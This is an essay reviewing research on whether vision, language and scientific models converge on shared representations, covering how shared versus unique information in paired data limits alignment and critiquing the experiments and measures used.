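### Artificial data with a known overlap

In real data, nobody knows exactly how much two sources share. Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*, therefore built artificial sources out of random bits:

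$$x_1 = [x_r,\,x_{u1}], \qquad x_2 = \phi\big([x_r,\,x_{u2}]\big)$$

Both sources contain the bits $x_r$, and each also has bits of its own. The function $\phi$ is a neural network that scrambles the second source. Assuming $\phi$ loses no information, adding layers to it raises heterogeneity without changing what the sources share. A label is computed from a chosen set of bits. The redundancy $R$ is the number of those bits that come from $x_r$, and the uniqueness $U$ is the number that do not.

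In a small invented example without the scrambling, source 1 contains the bits $s_1, s_2, a_1, a_2$ and source 2 contains $s_1, s_2, b_1, b_2$. The label is 1 if $s_1$ and $a_1$ are both 1, or if $s_2$ and $b_1$ are both 1. The label depends on four bits, of which two ($s_1$ and $s_2$) are shared, so $R = 2$. The other two ($a_1$ and $b_1$) each appear in only one source, so $U = 4 - 2 = 2$. The bits $a_2$ and $b_2$ also appear in only one source, but they don't count towards uniqueness because the label doesn't depend on them.

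Now suppose we train one network on each source to predict the label. Neither network can predict it perfectly, because each source lacks a bit needed to do so. Suppose also that each network represents every bit it keeps with one neuron, and that all these neurons have the same scale. If the bits are independent, the CKA between the two networks is the number of bits they both keep, divided by the geometric mean of the numbers of bits each keeps.

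| Network 1 keeps | Network 2 keeps | Best accuracy of 1 | Best accuracy of 2 | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1, s_2, a_1$ | $s_1, s_2, b_1$ | 81% | 81% | 0.67 |
| $s_1, s_2, a_1$ | $s_1, s_2$ | 81% | 69% | 0.82 |
| $s_1, s_2$ | $s_1, s_2$ | 69% | 69% | 1 |

The two networks can agree perfectly, but only if both discard a bit that would help them. When network 2 learns to use $b_1$, it becomes more accurate but less similar to network 1.

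In the experiments, the label used eight bits and each source had twelve. The first source's encoder had one layer and the second's had between one and ten. If both networks kept exactly the bits they needed, the formula above would give a CKA of 1 with no unique bits, 0.86 with two, 0.67 with four, 0.40 with six and 0 with eight. Real networks need not weight every bit equally, so these values are only a guide.

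*To Align or Not to Align* (Fang, Zhang and Chan, 2025), which reused the experiment's data, describes a fixed pool of eight shared bits, with four more in each source. Raising the uniqueness changes which of these bits the label depends on, but not how much the two sources have in common. The experiment therefore varies the training objective as much as the data, and the relevant quantity is how much of the information the objective *rewards* is shared. That quantity is clear enough for a classifier, but much less clear for a language model, whose objective rewards almost anything that helps to predict text.

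### A ceiling that depth does not raise

Tjandrasuwita and colleagues found the highest alignment that any of their trained networks reached at each level of uniqueness. This maximum almost always fell as uniqueness rose, with a rank correlation between −0.83 and −1.00, depending on how heavily they scrambled the second source. Neighbour overlap and a form of canonical correlation analysis gave the same result.

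They also ran the comparison with untrained networks. Alignment was the same at every level of uniqueness except the highest, where the label used no shared bits. Equal alignment is expected if the inputs overlap equally at every level, and the exception suggests that the highest level's dataset was built differently. The decline in trained networks must therefore come mostly from what they learned.

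The ceiling applies only to networks that do their task well. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues tuned their networks for accuracy, and the last row of the table above shows that networks could align perfectly if they were allowed to be less accurate.

Heterogeneity lowered alignment too. With a fully redundant label, the rank correlation between the number of scrambling layers and the highest alignment was −0.92. But here a larger network helped. Alignment rose with the surplus depth of the second encoder, meaning the number of its layers minus the number of scrambling layers, presumably because a deep encoder can undo more of the scrambling. As uniqueness increased, this benefit shrank and finally vanished:

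| Unique bits in the label (of 8) | Correlation of alignment with surplus depth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.43 |
| 6 | 0.49 |
| 8 | −0.05 |

This result fits the idea that heterogeneity and uniqueness are different obstacles. A better model can overcome differences in how two sources express the same information, but it can't recover information that a source doesn't contain. The result also agrees with Ziyin and Chuang's proof about linear networks, which makes an exception for differing data.

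### More accurate but less similar

According to Huh and colleagues, better models should be more alike. In the artificial data this held when the label was redundant and became unreliable as uniqueness rose. The next table gives the correlation between a network's accuracy and its alignment with the other network, for three amounts of scrambling:

| Unique bits in the label | 3 scrambling layers | 6 layers | 9 layers |
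|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| 6 | −0.19 | 0.36 | −0.35 |
| 8 | −0.01 | −0.30 | 0.13 |

Deeper networks were still more accurate at every level of uniqueness, but the improvement no longer brought them closer together. The four-bit example shows one way this can happen. A network moves towards the other as it gets better at extracting shared bits, and away as it gets better at extracting its own. If it improves at both, the correlation could have either sign.

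The individual correlations are noisy because accuracy varied by only a few percentage points between networks within each of these datasets, so I would not read much into any single negative value. At nine layers, similarity and accuracy were still strongly correlated when half of the label's bits were unique. The overall decline in correlation is much better supported than the claim that similarity harms accuracy, which a correlation couldn't establish.

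### Could the measure have produced these results?

The first version of the paper, from February 2025, used ordinary CKA without null calibration, so chance may have inflated its scores, though not by much. The hidden layers had 12 neurons, and Tjandrasuwita and colleagues compared 512 inputs at a time, so by Shi and colleagues' formula the average chance score is at most 12/511, or about 0.02.

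The paper reports the best match among all pairs of layers, but this choice probably doesn't explain why alignment rose with depth. If it did, the rise should appear at every level of uniqueness, yet it disappeared when the label was fully unique. Untrained networks did not show it either.

The version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning later that year switched to an unbiased form of CKA, which averages zero for unrelated representations, and the pattern stayed the same. The bias in the earlier scores would still matter if someone treated them as absolute amounts of agreement, for instance to say that half the information must be shared for a CKA of 0.5.

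### Captions with missing letters

To test real models, Tjandrasuwita and colleagues used the same 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and captions as Huh and colleagues, and the same families of vision and language models. In the first version of the test, they deleted a percentage of the characters in each caption and replaced a percentage of the pixels in each picture with random noise. The highest neighbour overlap fell as the damage increased. With 5% damage, language models that predicted text better were also better aligned with the vision model DINOv2, but this relation no longer held with 25% damage.

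Deleting letters from a caption removes information, but it also produces text unlike anything in the model's training data. A person can still read "a brwn hrse in a fild". A language model splits text into familiar chunks, and misspelled words break into unfamiliar ones, so its representation may change a lot even when little information is lost. Noisy pixels could have a similar effect on vision models.

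At 25% damage, the best language models in the comparison were small versions of BLOOM, ahead of every larger model. These models probably happened to cope better with broken words, rather than having the best grasp of the captions' content.

This objection undermines the deletion experiment as evidence about shared information, but it does not apply to the artificial data, where the researchers tested every network on the kind of input they had trained it on.

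For the published version, Tjandrasuwita and colleagues replaced the damaged captions with fluent ones. They had GPT-4 rewrite each caption ten times, changing between 10% and 100% of its meaning. In the example from their instructions, golden hues over a sunset sea first become crimson and violet, and then the sun rises instead of setting. The rewritten captions stay grammatical, so unfamiliar spelling can no longer explain the results.

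Alignment still fell as more of the meaning was altered, with a rank correlation of about −0.95 between the highest alignment and the share of altered meaning for five families of vision models. The odd result for small models disappeared, and larger language models again did better than smaller ones. Distribution shift therefore probably explains that anomaly but not the main trend.

The relation between alignment and language performance changed less than before:

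| Altered meaning | Slope of alignment against performance (DINOv2) | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.112 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0.071 | 0.90 |
| 90% | 0.024 | 0.61 |

The slope becomes much flatter, but better language models remain better aligned even at 90%. Some flattening is inevitable because all the scores are approaching chance and have less room to differ.

### Bad captions or different training?

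A larger problem with both caption experiments is that they changed only the test data. The vision and language models had already been trained, so their falling scores can't show that training on sources with less in common makes networks diverge.

The rewritten captions also don't quite fit the definition of uniqueness. Adding the photographer's name to a correct description would give a caption unique information, but changing a sunset to a sunrise makes it wrong about the picture. At 100%, the caption describes a different scene, so comparing it with the original picture is close to shuffling the pairs, which would lower the score of any two aligned networks. The experiment shows that alignment scores depend on how well the test pairs match, which is a useful but weaker conclusion than the one from the artificial data.

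Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, gives a way to separate a poor caption from a real disagreement between networks. Several people describing the same scene will mention different things. The representation of one caption is then the average representation of all possible captions of that scene, plus a deviation specific to that caption. If the deviations are unrelated to the picture, the observed score splits into factors:

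$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{observed}} = \mathrm{CKA}^{*}\times A_{\text{picture}}\times A_{\text{caption}}$$

Here $\mathrm{CKA}^{*}$ is the alignment between the averages, and each $A$ is a reliability between 0 and 1. In the simplest case, averaging $r$ captions gives

$$A_{\text{caption}} = \frac{1}{1+\lambda/r}$$

where $\lambda$ is the variation between captions of one scene relative to the variation between scenes. Take $\lambda = 1$, a true alignment of 0.40 and a perfectly reliable picture. One caption per picture would give an observed score of 0.20, and the average of five captions would give 0.33, although the networks are the same in both cases.

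Kutlu tested a more general version of this on 5,000 video clips with 20 captions each. A prediction based on two captions per clip matched the scores obtained by averaging 6, 12 and 18 captions to within 0.004 on average. The correction also changed how models ranked. On raw scores, a sentence encoder with 22 million weights was better aligned with DINOv2 than any language model with 7 billion, but after correction it fell behind the Pythia models on the video clips. Its advantage on the clips had come from representing different captions of the same scene consistently.

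Averaging can't recover anything that every caption leaves out. If no caption mentions the wallpaper pattern, that information stays unique to the picture however many are averaged. (Koepke and colleagues found that more detailed captions raise alignment, but only up to a point.) A low corrected score is therefore better evidence of missing shared information than a low raw score, but it could still reflect a real difference between the networks.

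### Digits, sentiment and sarcasm

Tjandrasuwita and colleagues also trained new networks on five datasets from MultiBench, a collection of tasks with several kinds of input. These networks learned from the sources being compared, which avoids the problem with the captions. For each kind of input, the researchers trained 30 Transformers, using one to ten layers and three random seeds for each depth. They measured each Transformer's alignment with the best network for another kind of input, then correlated the alignment with the Transformer's performance.

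| Dataset | Task | Correlations of alignment with performance |
|---|---|---|
| AV-MNIST | Identify a digit from its picture or a recording | 0.89 (pictures) and 0.72 (sound) |
| MUStARD | Detect sarcasm in television shows | 0.02 to 0.44 |
| MOSI | Judge sentiment in opinion videos | −0.41 to 0.40 |
| UR-FUNNY | Detect humour in talks | −0.37 to 0.28 |
| MOSEI | Judge sentiment in online videos | −0.64 to −0.09 |

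These figures are from the published version. The first version reported even higher digit correlations, 0.944 and 0.974. The correlation for sound fell from 0.974 to 0.723 between versions, which is a large change for what should be the same experiment, so the exact values deserve little weight. Both versions show the contrast with the other four datasets.

The proposed explanation is that a written "7" and a spoken "seven" carry the same information about the digit, while a speaker's words, voice and face each reveal something different about what that person feels. The most negative values fit this explanation fairly well. They come from the text networks in MOSEI, at −0.64 when compared with sound and −0.48 when compared with video. Fang and colleagues estimate that 0.248 units of information about sentiment in that dataset are unique to the text, 0.127 are shared by the text and sound,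 and only 0.001 are unique to the sound. A text network that gets better at its task would therefore mostly be learning information that isn't available to the sound network.

Still, this compares one redundant dataset with four others that differ from it in many ways. For example, identifying digits is easy and has a clear right answer, while detecting sarcasm is hard and the sarcasm dataset, MUStARD, has only 690 clips. With 30 networks, a correlation has to exceed about 0.36 in size to be distinguishable from zero. Only nine of the 24 correlations for the four harder datasets are that large, and five of those are negative and four positive, so the results for these datasets are better described as weak and inconsistent than as negative.

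Estimates of how much real sources share are also shaky. Fang and colleagues estimate the redundancy of AV-MNIST at 0.17 and the information unique to the pictures at 0.97. Only about 14% of the information about the digit would then be shared, less than for any pair of sources they examined in MOSEI or MUStARD. The redundancy figure is doubtful because, even with the 0.03 unique to the recordings, it implies that a recording carries only 0.20 units of information about the digit. Identifying one of ten equally likely digits takes 3.3 bits (2.3 in natural units), and clear recordings of spoken digits should come much closer to that. Fang and colleagues' appendix also describes the dataset as highly redundant. They find that the information in MUStARD is mostly synergy, so its weak correlations may have little to do with uniqueness.

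### Forcing two networks to agree

In all the experiments so far, any alignment emerged on its own. Researchers can also enforce it by adding a loss term that pulls the vectors of paired inputs together, as CLIP's objective does. If unique information prevents independent networks from aligning, enforcing alignment should reduce accuracy on tasks that depend on that information.

Fang and colleagues tested this by training two encoders together with the loss

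$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{align}}$$

for values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 2. (This $\lambda$ is the strength of the enforced alignment and has nothing to do with Kutlu's.) They used the artificial data again, with an eight-bit label:

| Shared bits in the label | Accuracy as $\lambda$ rises |
|---|---|
| 0 or 2 | Falls steadily |
| 4 | Rises until $\lambda$ is about 0.4–0.6, then falls |
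| 6 or 8 | Rises, then levels off |

Alignment scores rose in every case, even when accuracy collapsed. This is stronger evidence than the earlier correlations because the researchers set the alignment strength themselves. It shows that the same increase in similarity can help or harm accuracy, depending on what the label requires.

However, the size of the harm probably depends on the width of the networks. Each encoder had only 12 neurons per layer. When the label used none of the eight shared bits, the alignment term still rewarded encoding all of them, which must have left little room for the bits the label did use. A wider network might have had room for both. Fang and colleagues also scored each encoder separately, so their results don't show how well a system that combines both sources would perform.

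Results on real data are less consistent. On MOSEI, a dataset with both shared and unique information, the text encoder did best at a moderate $\lambda$ of 0.75. On MUStARD, enforced alignment raised the accuracy of the video encoder from 54% to 62% and that of the sound encoder from 58% to 66%, even though the estimated redundancy was low. Fang and colleagues attribute these gains to the small amount of shared information. But the test set has only 138 clips, so each gain amounts to about 11 clips, and some of it could be due to chance.

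In a more practical test, Tjandrasuwita and colleagues tried to predict when enforcing alignment would help a model recognise a film's genre from its poster and plot summary. For ten genres, they first measured how closely alignment tracked accuracy across existing language models. They then fine-tuned CLIP on 1,024 labelled films with different weights on the alignment term. Enforcing more alignment generally helped for the four genres where the relation was strongest, but made no difference or lowered accuracy for the other six. The two groups were barely separated, with slopes of 0.080 for the sixth genre and 0.090 for the seventh, but the method needs little compute and few labels.

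There is theory behind the cost of enforced alignment. Shihata (2026), in *Asymmetric Multimodal Learning*, analyses an objective that rewards what two representations $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ have in common and charges for everything they retain from their inputs:

$$I(Z_1;Z_2) - \beta\big[I(Z_1;X_1)+I(Z_2;X_2)\big]$$

Keeping a bit that both sources contain adds 1 to the first term and $2\beta$ to the penalty, so it is worthwhile if $\beta$ is below ½. Keeping a bit that only one source contains adds $\beta$ to the penalty and nothing to the first term, so the best solution drops it, even if a later task needs it. If the two representations match exactly, they can retain at most the redundant information. A larger network on top can't restore what the encoders have discarded.

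This argument depends partly on a penalty for retained information, which ordinary contrastive training does not explicitly include. In *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, Cai et al. (2025) reach a similar conclusion for contrastive training itself. They find that, under mild assumptions, it captures exactly those aspects of the content that the paired text neither omits nor distorts. On this account, the colour of the wallpaper drops out of the representation whether the caption leaves out the wallpaper or gets its colour wrong.

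Shihata also trained networks on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated pictures of simple solids with questions about them, such as how many blue cubes are behind a cylinder. When the networks were trained only to align each picture with its question, they answered 21% of the questions correctly. Adding a term that made the networks predict hidden parts of their own inputs raised this to 28%, and giving each network a separate part for information that the other source lacks raised it to 40%. This is an extreme case, since a question hardly describes its picture. Captions overlap with their pictures far more, so CLIP-style training should lose less information, although it still doesn't reward keeping what the captions leave out.

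## Do larger models and richer data make up for missing shared information?

Captions usually leave out most of what a picture shows, but longer captions could include more, and a capable language model can infer some of what is missing. If a caption mentions a zebra, the model can infer the stripes but not which way the animal is facing, which a fuller caption could include. Under Huh and colleagues' weaker hypothesis, shared information and model capacity limit alignment, so better captions should raise the limit and better models should get closer to it.

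With pretrained models and real data, a low score can have at least three causes, which call for different remedies:

| Obstacle | Example | What might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| One source lacks the information | No caption mentions which way the zebra faces | A fuller description |
| The information is there, but the representation or the link between models makes no use of it | A caption gives the order of two events, but the model's vector hardly depends on it | A prompt, another way of extracting the vector, or more paired examples |
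| The inputs are unlike the training data | A model trained on crystals receives a large organic molecule | Broader training data |

### Longer captions help up to a point

Koepke and colleagues had Google's Gemini describe ImageNet pictures at several lengths, from one short sentence to more than 1,000 words. They compared the vision model DINOv2 with 12 language models at each length, using null calibration. Alignment rose with description length but levelled off at 100 to 250 words.

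The 1,024 Wikipedia pictures gave a similar result. As the captions grew longer, the rank correlation between distances in vision models and those in language models rose from 0.48 to 0.64, and CKA rose from 0.66 to 0.82. Pairs of language models given the same Gemini captions reached rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.99. With the original Wikipedia captions, two language models from different families reached only 0.75, so those captions probably lowered the scores in earlier studies.

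Koepke and colleagues conclude that the remaining gap comes from how the models organise information, because richer captions would otherwise have closed it. This is plausible, but the language models' vectors are averages over all the words in a caption, so a detail that appears once in 500 words may barely change the vector. The detail could therefore be in the caption but missing from the vector. Two language models would still agree with each other, because both average over the same words.

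### Several captions for the same scene

Combining several people's captions also raises alignment. Zhu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Reflections*, compared vision and language models on 1,024 short videos, each with ten captions by different people. Joining all ten captions together, instead of using one, raised neighbour overlap by about 60% on average. More video frames helped too. A simple formula fitted the scores closely:

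$$\text{score} = S_\infty - C_f\,n_f^{-\alpha} - C_c\,n_c^{-\beta}$$

Here $n_f$ is the number of frames and $n_c$ the number of captions, and the other quantities are fitted separately for each pair of models. For DINOv2 and the language model Gemma 2, the formula gives about 0.19 with one frame and one caption, and 0.36 with eight frames and ten captions. The limit $S_\infty$ is 0.37 for this pair, and 0.41 for VideoMAEv2, a model trained on video. These limits are extrapolations, but they suggest that more frames and captions of the same kind would add little.

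Some of the gain doesn't come from new information. When Zhu and colleagues had Gemini split one long caption into ten short ones, the ten together aligned better with the video than the original, although they should contain nothing new. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) averaged the vectors of up to 15 captions per photograph, five written by people and the rest paraphrases of those. Alignment rose until about ten captions, at least half of which must have been paraphrases. Kutlu's explanation fits here, since averaging cancels the peculiarities of individual wordings.

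Extra captions can also lower the score if researchers enter them as separate items. Koepke and colleagues used one collection with up to 12 generated pictures per text and another with up to 11 generated captions per picture. The overlap at $k = 10$ fell from 0.119 to 0.012 as they added pictures, and from 0.110 to 0.008 as they added captions.

Overlap falls because of how it counts neighbours. Suppose a text about a red barn comes with 12 pictures. Each picture's nearest neighbours are mostly the other pictures of that barn, but the text appears only once, so its nearest neighbours in the language model are texts about other things. Koepke and colleagues attribute the fall to the measure. CKA on the same vectors stayed between 0.63 and 0.66 as they added pictures, and between 0.47 and 0.50 as they added captions. The experiment is therefore not evidence that the models diverge. It does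 show that the original comparison depended on matching each picture with exactly one caption, whereas about a quarter of the pictures in the full Wikipedia collection have several.

### Do stronger language models still come closer?

Koepke and colleagues fitted a straight line to the alignment and test scores of the 19 older language models in their study, then checked how well it predicted the alignment of 36 newer ones. They measured the fit as

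$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i (a_i-\hat a_i)^2}{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}$$

where $a_i$ is a model's alignment with DINOv2, $\hat a_i$ is the line's prediction and $\bar a$ is the average alignment of the group. A value of 1 is a perfect prediction. A negative value means that guessing the average for every model would have worked better than using the line.

| Language test | $R^2$, older models | $R^2$, newer models |
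|---|---|---|
| Predicting Wikipedia text | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Everyday inference (HellaSwag) | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Science questions (ARC) | 0.70 | −0.58 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 0.43 | −0.66 |
| Logical reasoning (LogiQA2) | 0.43 | −1.41 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.34 | −1.75 |

The old trend clearly fails on the last four tests. It also fails when the comparison includes only models without later training to follow instructions or to reason, and against all four sizes of DINOv2. But $R^2$ can be negative even if alignment doesn't fall. If the newer models all have similar alignment, the denominator in $R^2$ is small, and even modest errors make $R^2$ strongly negative.

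Caption quality seems to matter. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* compared 21 language models with DINOv3, the successor of DINOv2. The correlation between the language models' general knowledge and their alignment with DINOv3 was 0.46 with Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with long, careful captions written by people. The correlation was still 0.59 after a language model cut the careful captions to about a tenth of their length, so the captions' accuracy and focus on visible things may matter more than their length. Mathematics scores did not correlate significantly with alignment.

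The two studies can both be right, because the 21 models include old and weak ones such as BLOOMZ. A correlation across all of them doesn't show that the strongest models are still becoming more aligned with vision models. In other media, Koepke and colleagues found that as language models improved, their alignment with a video model rose only slightly and their alignment with a sound model didn't rise. The sound captions were very short, which may explain the lack of a rise with the sound model.

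### Broad agreement and different details

Even with richer captions and stronger models, a gap remains between the representations of vision and language models, and its size depends on how much weight the measure gives to fine distinctions. On ImageNet, the CKA between vision and language models was 83–92% of the CKA between two vision models, but the rank correlation of distances was only 51–58% of the value for two vision models.

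To see why, Koepke and colleagues kept only the few directions in which each model's vectors varied most. The rank correlation between DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama was 0.75 with three directions and 0.55 with all of them. Those three directions accounted for about 80% of the weight in CKA, which is why CKA looks so favourable. The pattern held for almost all of the 12 language models. But adding the remaining directions lowered the correlation by at most 0.02 between two vision models and 0.003 between two language models.

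Koepke and colleagues infer that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the finer details differently. They argue that the remaining directions are not noise, because restoring them makes each model's ordering more like its full ordering. But this would happen even if the directions were noise, since restoring them turns the truncated model back into the full one. The agreement between models of the same kind is better evidence, because two separately trained vision models are unlikely to share the same noise.

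The claim about categories is less secure because agreement, relative to that between two vision models, was almost as high within single classes as for the class centres. The low overall figure comes mostly from comparing individual pictures across classes. A class centre should agree better because it averages over many pictures and captions, which is also why using several captions improves agreement.

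Neighbour overlap also depends on more than three directions. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* found that keeping about 100 directions of the language vectors preserved most of the overlap, while compressing them much further destroyed it. So vision and language models share some structure beyond the broadest categories.

### Information that is present but has little effect

Zhu and colleagues tested word order with 180 artificial clips, in which one coloured shape appears before or after another. For example, the language models' nearest neighbour to "a red square appears after a blue square" tended to be "a blue square appears after a red square", which means the opposite. The equivalent caption, "a blue square appears before a red square", was further away. The captions specify the order, but the vectors depend mainly on which words occur, at least in the layers that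 best matched the video models.

The way researchers extract a vector can matter as much as the caption. Huh and colleagues found strong alignment with vision when they averaged a language model's vectors over all tokens, but not when they used only the last token's vector. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) added prompts that cue a language model to imagine or describe what a caption would look like. This raised the overlap with a vision model for some captions and lowered it for others, in one case by shifting the representation from the landscape in the caption to unrelated associations. The prompts add no facts about the picture, so these changes come from how the model uses the information it already has.

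### A zebra that becomes a striped giraffe

*Vision-Language Models Fail to Generalize Across Modalities* (ICLR 2026) claims to refute a strong version of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) seems to give a fuller account of the same work.

Many vision-language models join a vision network to a language model through an adapter, a small trainable part that converts the vision network's vectors into inputs for the language model. Gideoni and colleagues removed captioned pictures of some things, such as zebras and pizzas, from the data used to connect the two. The vision network could already classify zebras, and the language model could answer questions about them. If the two networks arranged concepts in the same way, an adapter trained on other things should also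 work for zebras, much as a mapping fitted to some English and Spanish words can translate others.

| System | Correct without the concepts in the paired data | Correct with the full data |
|---|---|---|
| Matching texts to pictures, 210 million weights | 3.8% | 81.0% |
| Describing pictures, 210 million weights | 1.2% | 84.0% |
| Describing pictures, 7 billion weights | 21.5% | 87.3% |

More complex adapters barely helped. The largest system described one zebra as a black and white striped giraffe, so it had received information about the stripes but not the animal's name.

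The pictures and the language model both contained the necessary information, and with the full data the same small networks with a linear adapter named the objects 84% of the time. The experiment therefore shows that available information went unused, not that a source lacked it. It is good evidence that the two networks arrange concepts too differently for an adapter to extend reliably to new ones.

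The larger system may have done better because of its size or because some pictures slipped through the filter. In an early run, about 20 overlooked captions with the spelling "tooth brush" were enough to make the system detect toothbrushes much more often. A stricter filter roughly halved its accuracy on the removed concepts.

Gideoni and colleagues also argue that no linear map can align existing vision and language representations. They prove that a linear map taking each concept's vector $v_i$ in one model to its vector $w_i$ in another exists exactly when, for all numbers $a_i$,

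$$\sum_i a_i v_i = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \sum_i a_i w_i = 0.$$

For example, if king − queen = man − woman in the first model, the same must hold in the second. They tested 15,455 such analogies between 746 words, using several pictures to represent each word. The correct answer was among the ten nearest concepts more than 75% of the time for every text model, but less than 45% of the time for every vision model.

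This doesn't establish what they claim, because the condition works in one direction only. In an example from their own paper, four concepts have these positions:

| Concept | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | (1, 1) |
| B | 2 | (2, 1) |
| C | 3 | (3, 2) |
| D | 4 | (4, 2) |

No linear map leads from the first model to the second, because D is four times A in the first but not in the second. A map in the other direction only has to drop the second number, which might stand for something like the lighting. Likewise, an analogy that holds in text but not in pictures rules out an exact map from text to pictures, but the adapters work in the other direction, converting pictures into text.

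The theorem also concerns exact equations, but real analogies are only approximate. If the chosen layer of a vision model has 768 neurons, the vectors of 746 concepts will normally be linearly independent, so there is a linear map that takes them exactly to the same concepts' vectors in any text model. This map may be useless for new concepts, but that is a separate problem from whether a map exists.

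Their other comparison is also hard to interpret. They measured how much the cosine similarities of the same items differed between models, scaled so that two closely related text models differed by 1. DINOv3 differed from a text model by 3.3 but from CLIP's vision network by 10.9. Because two vision models can differ this much, the measure cannot isolate the effect of having different media.

Gideoni and colleagues trained 37 vision-language models, each with a different vision network of the same design. Models whose vision network overlapped more with the language model tended to do better on four tests that such systems often fail, but not on two reasoning tests. This result fits their explanation, but it is only a correlation.

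This work counts against the strongest version of the hypothesis, in which capable models become equivalent whatever information their data contain. Huh and colleagues had already made an exception for information that one medium can't convey, and Gideoni and colleagues accept that partial alignment probably occurs. Gideoni and colleagues base their prediction that the gap will persist at every scale on differences between pictures and text, and did not test it by steadily increasing model size.

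### Molecules, materials and proteins

In scientific data, by contrast, two descriptions of a molecule can contain nearly the same information. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 models. Some take molecules as strings of symbols, some take the three-dimensional positions of atoms, and others take protein sequences or structures. A few are general language models.

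Their main measure is a version of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are close neighbours in both models. On small molecules, models of strings and models of atomic positions aligned better than the best vision–language pairs in Huh and colleagues' study, although the data are too different for a direct comparison. These molecules were all close to their most stable shape, which the string largely determines even though it does not state it. Sequence and structure models of proteins aligned almost twice as strongly as the best string–position pairs for small molecules. We would expect both results if shared information limits alignment.

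On inorganic materials, models that predicted energies more accurately had representations more similar to those of the most accurate model, UMA Medium. Models of different designs trained on the same data were more alike than models of one design trained on different data. But accuracy did not guarantee similarity, since the model MACE-OFF predicted the energies of small molecules well yet differed from the other accurate models.

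Edamadaka and colleagues then gave the models larger and more varied molecules, which were unlike most of the models' training data. Close neighbours now matched less often, but by broader measures the models became *more* alike. One of these, information imbalance, takes each input's nearest neighbour in model $f$ and looks up its rank $r^g$ among the neighbours in model $g$:

$$\Delta(f\to g) \approx \frac{2}{N}\,\big\langle r^g \,\big|\, r^f = 1\big\rangle$$

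The angle brackets denote an average over the $N$ inputs. The result is close to 0 if $f$ predicts the neighbourhoods of $g$ well, and about 1 if the two are unrelated. With 50,000 inputs, an average rank of 500 gives 0.02, although neighbours of that rank are far outside the 25 nearest that the main measure used. So two models can agree broadly but disagree about close neighbours.

Information imbalance shows that the models encode similar information, but it doesn't measure how much they encode. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that the models encode little because they predicted the energies of these molecules poorly. The researchers describe the models as collapsing onto representations that lack important chemical features. For these molecules, the models also grouped by design rather than by training data.

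The similarity may partly reflect obvious properties of the inputs, such as molecule size, which even an untrained network could pick up. Usama and Chang found untrained language models more alike than trained ones, probably for a similar reason. Running untrained versions of each scientific model on both kinds of input would help settle this. Missing information can't explain the poor predictions of the models that received the full atomic coordinates. Edamadaka and colleagues recommend more varied training data, like UMA's.
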